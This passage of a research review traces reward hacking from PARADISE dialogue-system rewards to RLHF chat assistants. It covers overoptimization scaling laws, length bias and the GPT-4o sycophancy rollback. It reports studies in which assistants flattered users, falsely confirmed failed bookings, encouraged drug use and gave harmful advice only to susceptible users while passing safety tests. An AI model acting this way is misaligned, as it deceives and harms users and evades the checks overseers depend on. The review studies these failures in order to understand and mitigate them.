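σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward in the log, r is the correlation in their bound, and χ² is the bound's measure of distance from the logged behaviour. A perfect proxy needs no penalty. For the ELVIS equation, λ would be 0.78σ. For Rieser and Lemon's equation, which fits less well, it would be 0.93σ, close to the maximum. Their policy listed far fewer songs than the wizards had. Users liked that change, and a penalty this strong might well have blocked it.

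The penalty applies to both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate why with a simulated diabetes patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the logged policy, but it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a dialogue system that skips confirmations slightly more often in every state could end up in conversations about the wrong city, which are rare in the log.

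The tests used five simulated environments, none of them a task-oriented dialogue system. In the table, higher values are better, and the last column gives the result of training on the true reward, which a designer normally cannot do.

| Environment | Logged policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
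| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all five cases. The penalised policy achieved about 85% of the gain available from the true reward in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues say that applying their theorem can provably avoid reward hacking but does not guarantee any improvement.

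These results are also for the best penalty strength in each case. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths, and picking the best one requires the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* raises this objection and a practical one. The algorithm estimates χ² with a neural network that learns to tell new situations from logged ones. In the original implementation, the network received too little training, so the policy still visited some situations that were not in the log. More training reduced these visits considerably.

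The same paper proposes training the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the observed correlation. When the averages and standard deviations are set to 0 and 1, the worst case for a policy is:

r × [gain in proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − [gain in proxy]²)

In the earlier example with three ways of handling a call, this formula guarantees that always using the good way raises quality by at least 0.70 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guaranteed 0.55, so the new formula is a little less pessimistic about policies that resemble the log. The actual gain is 1.0. For the rare, bad way, the formula's worst case is a fall of 2.2, which matches the actual fall.

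In the same five environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case results than those trained with the original method, and roughly comparable true rewards. The true correlation is unknown in practice, and the researchers note that there is no principled way to choose r. They chose the value that gave the best worst-case result.

One variant, close to the PARADISE setting, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and optimizes for the worst set of weights. This would suit a designer who knows that callers care about recognition, length and success but doubts the fitted weights. The variant's advantage shrank on rewards that included features absent from training, and callers are often annoyed by such features. No version offers guarantees for behaviour absent from the log, such as hanging up.

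### Which remedies still need people to give ratings?

| Remedy | Ratings before training | Fresh ratings from the new policy's users |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the reward | Yes | Yes, in every round (204 dialogues in Rieser and Lemon's trial) |
| Turn-by-turn estimates | Expert scores for logged dialogues | None |
| Asking when unsure | None | About 150 per policy in Su and colleagues' study |
| Randomised comparison | None | Every call compared, about 1,130 to detect 0.2 points |
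| Penalty for leaving the log | Enough to fit the reward and estimate r | None in theory, some if the designer tunes the penalty |

Turn-by-turn estimates and penalties need no new ratings, but their main tests involved no real users, so a designer who relies on either is still predicting what callers will think. Training on turn-by-turn estimates raised those same estimates in simulation, and the penalties worked in simulators that could compute the true reward.

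Checking a new policy's predicted satisfaction takes far fewer ratings than learning from ratings, because the designer has to estimate only the policy's average rating. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, ratings from 100 different callers would usually be enough to detect an error of a third of a point in the prediction, and about 280 would be enough to detect an error of 0.2.

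## Does the problem recur in chat assistants trained on user feedback?

Developers of chat assistants follow a similar procedure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Training then shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Most reward models assume that the scores r determine people's choices as follows:

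P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores two points above its rival should win 88% of the comparisons.

Comparing answers in pairs removes one weakness of PARADISE. Both answers respond to the same request, and normally the same person judges them, so a generous judge or an easy question can't make one answer look better. This prevents the kind of distortion that clear speakers caused in the weight on recognition in the earlier invented example. Thumbs-up ratings from the public lack this protection because each user rates a different conversation, as ELVIS's callers did. Even in paired comparisons, features of the answers themselves can still be confounded.

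In other respects the chat assistant is the harder case. A designer can read the four weights in the ELVIS equation and notice that one of them rewards rejections, but a reward model has millions or billions of parameters and no list of predictors. The assistant also has far more freedom because a language model composes every word, while ELVIS could choose only among strategies that its designers had written.

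### Where the true reward peaks

To see when a score stops tracking what people want, researchers would have to collect fresh human judgements throughout training, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, avoided the expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model to score well on them. Since the gold model could score any answer, the researchers could use its scores as the true reward and track them throughout the optimisation.

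They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, the researchers used KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in true reward:

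best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the true reward rises and then falls while the smaller model's score keeps going up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

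The researchers show that independent noise would not produce the fall if it were normally distributed or small and bounded. They think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they were more robust to optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

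Two of the findings are relevant to remedies for dialogue systems. A penalty on KL divergence had an effect like stopping early and did not raise the true reward achievable at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculated the benefit of refitting the reward model on fresh labels. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, splitting the optimisation into k rounds raises the final true reward by β d log k. Refitting therefore offsets the decline but does not reduce the noise that α reflects.

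Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's judgements serve as the true reward. So a system can over-optimise human judgements even without an explicit reward model.

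The 2022 experiments found no clean rule for how much the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward cannot exceed:

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the score. More data raises the ceiling slowly: if p were 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by 37%.

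Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in M explained 57% of the variation in the peak true reward, a line in log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of log M explained 99.2%, so the results for that model don't distinguish between the last two. They found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have, and they leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

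### Response length

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form of reward hacking exploits writing style, particularly response length. People tend to rate longer answers higher, the reward model learns this, and the assistant learns to write more. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a study by Singhal and colleagues in which longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward.

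The effect on answer length is still large. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, against a reward model. Its average answer on one benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words). When the reward was rescaled to account for length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, at least as high as with ordinary training. The extra thousand or so tokens therefore added little or nothing to the score. A language model grades this benchmark, and such judges tend to favour longer answers, which should have helped the model trained without rescaling.

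Developers have responded by building reward models meant not to favour long answers, and some of these models overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer, almost three times as long. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

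Correcting a reward model's scores for length can overshoot. Suppose the model gives one extra point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing after that, and all the logged answers have between 100 and 300 words. A line fitted to those answers has a slope of one point per 100 words, and subtracting it removes the effect of length from their scores. But a 500-word answer now loses two points relative to a 300-word one, even when the question needs the longer answer.

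Removing the reward for length can also push the assistant towards another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. They repeated the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
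|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened answers, as intended, but the assistant also became less accurate on trivia and more confident. Training without the penalty left both trivia accuracy and confidence at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, because hedging takes words, and that reward models already prefer confident answers.

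The study by Lamparth and colleagues comes closest to repeating the PARADISE problem. They regress the reward model's scores on features such as length and confidence, using a fixed set of answers. The coefficients correspond to PARADISE weights, except that they predict a reward model's score instead of a person's rating. The usual correction sets the length coefficient to zero in the fixed set. In the answers that the newly trained assistant writes, that coefficient is generally not zero, and the coefficients on other features have changed too.

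Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on the fixed set alone can tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in it. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, but different starting models. The tests give the same results in all four, yet after training, one assistant has improved cleanly, one has improved while exploiting another feature, and two have become worse. Walker's cross-validation had the same limitation. Telling these outcomes apart requires examining answers from the assistants trained before and after the correction, and measuring features other than the one corrected. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough to do this.

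### Which features do people actually prefer?

A reward built only on features that cause people's preferences would avoid this kind of failure. Changing one feature at a time is easier in text than in speech, because a researcher can lengthen an answer without changing its content but can't make a caller speak more clearly and leave everything else the same. Fein and colleagues used pairs of short and padded answers to find the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, then removed that component before the model computed its score. The score gap between short and padded answers shrank, and the reward model remained about as accurate.

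The same method reduced the reward models' penalty for hedging. Before this correction, opening a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. The method did not work well for sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them), which Fein and colleagues could not capture with a single direction. A later study by Lamparth and colleagues, which shares three authors with theirs, found that the correction lowered the true reward for one of the five reward models.

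These experiments show what causes the reward model's score, but not what causes people's preferences. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people to compare answers that differ in only one feature. Lamparth and colleagues argue that ordinary preference data cannot identify those causes, because many different reward functions explain the same choices equally well, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. Researchers need experiments, verified answers or stronger assumptions to tell these functions apart.

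The distinction also applies to systems that estimate satisfaction from behaviour. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a model that predicts how satisfied people are with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. To find out which signals influence the estimate, the researchers remove one at a time and have a stronger language model estimate satisfaction again. They then reward the predicting model for interpreting those signals correctly. This should make the predictions more accurate, but a signal can influence the estimate without affecting the user. Someone who leaves the page quickly, for example, may have found the answer or given up.

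### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The release ran from Thursday 24 April to the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

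OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and says that their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, it believes the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

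Adding a new reward term can make training favour flattery even if the old terms stay unchanged. Suppose that a flattering answer scores half a point below a frank one on the main signal but a full point above it on users' ratings. The frank answer has the higher total score as long as the ratings have less than half the weight of the main signal. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, although the main signal still penalises it.

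Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

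The analogy with PARADISE is weakest in the user trial. The danger with a PARADISE function is that predicted satisfaction rises while users' actual ratings do not, but the users who tried this model apparently did like it. A randomised comparison of ratings, which avoids the problem of confounded predictors, would also have favoured the update, and OpenAI's trial was much like one. The problem was that what users liked in the moment differed from what OpenAI thought was good for them. The 2022 experiments deliberately left out this difference by treating the gold model's labels as the truth.

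OpenAI's two accounts differ in how much of the problem they attribute to user ratings. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later, more tentative account lists changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The account also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account compares versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

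### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had published a controlled experiment on the same question in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The training used the ratings directly, with no reward model. As with GPT-4o, any harm therefore had to come from the ratings and not from a poor prediction of them.

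In one scenario the assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded, or discouraged the user from making the trip. PARADISE's kappa would detect a false confirmation because it compares the outcome with an answer key, but the caller's own report of success, which the ELVIS equation used, would not. In other scenarios the assistant learned to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

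Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy scenario respond well to harmful advice. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognise them from the background information in the conversation, and it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. An average over all users barely shows this, because if harmful answers went only to those users, the overall share of harmful answers could rise by at most two percentage points. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

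Neither remedy they tried was reliable. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material, improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy scenario. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking scenario, though, the assistant stopped giving false confirmations but steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty also replaced one fault with another.

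The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Williams and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. They concede that the feedback in one scenario, where users have a good experience after following harmful advice, is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real users rating this way would be enough to produce the behaviour. They found the same behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but did not test it on real people, which would have been costly and ethically difficult.

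### Service agents in 2026

Companies that build customer-service agents have returned to something very like a performance function. Researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained an agent to handle complaints about late, damaged or missing food orders. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, reward each of its turns with:

final satisfaction + Σ wⱼ sⱼ − λ × (1 if the agent offers a voucher)

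A language model playing the customer supplies the satisfaction score. Each sⱼ is a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 that another language model gives for a principle such as empathy or following company rules. As in PARADISE, the reward subtracts a weighted cost, but here a controller sets the weight λ, rather than anyone's ratings. It raises or lowers λ during training to keep the share of conversations with a voucher near 30%.

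| Version of the 7-billion-parameter agent | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| No voucher penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Penalty adjusted by the controller | 2.74 | 30.8% |

Gao and colleagues explain the first row by arguing that an agent without the penalty uses compensation to raise satisfaction. The table only partly supports this, because the agent with no penalty gave out more vouchers than the controlled one but satisfied its customers less. GPT-4.1, which had no special training, offered vouchers in 70% of the same conversations but scored only 1.91. A larger agent trained with the controller reached 3.05, compared with 2.15 for a version trained only to imitate good conversations. All of these scores come from simulated customers, so they measure estimated satisfaction, as with Ultes and colleagues' bus system.

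Other systems use a simulated user's reaction as a proxy for satisfaction. The service chatbot in *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) tries to collect information from customers while helping them. It earns a reward when a simulated customer supplies the information and a penalty when the customer refuses or shows annoyance, so a customer who resents the question but answers politely counts as a success.

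*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) describes a chat agent whose reward depends on how likely a simulated user is to end the conversation at each turn. Conversation length is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction in open-ended chat, so this reward is ambiguous too.
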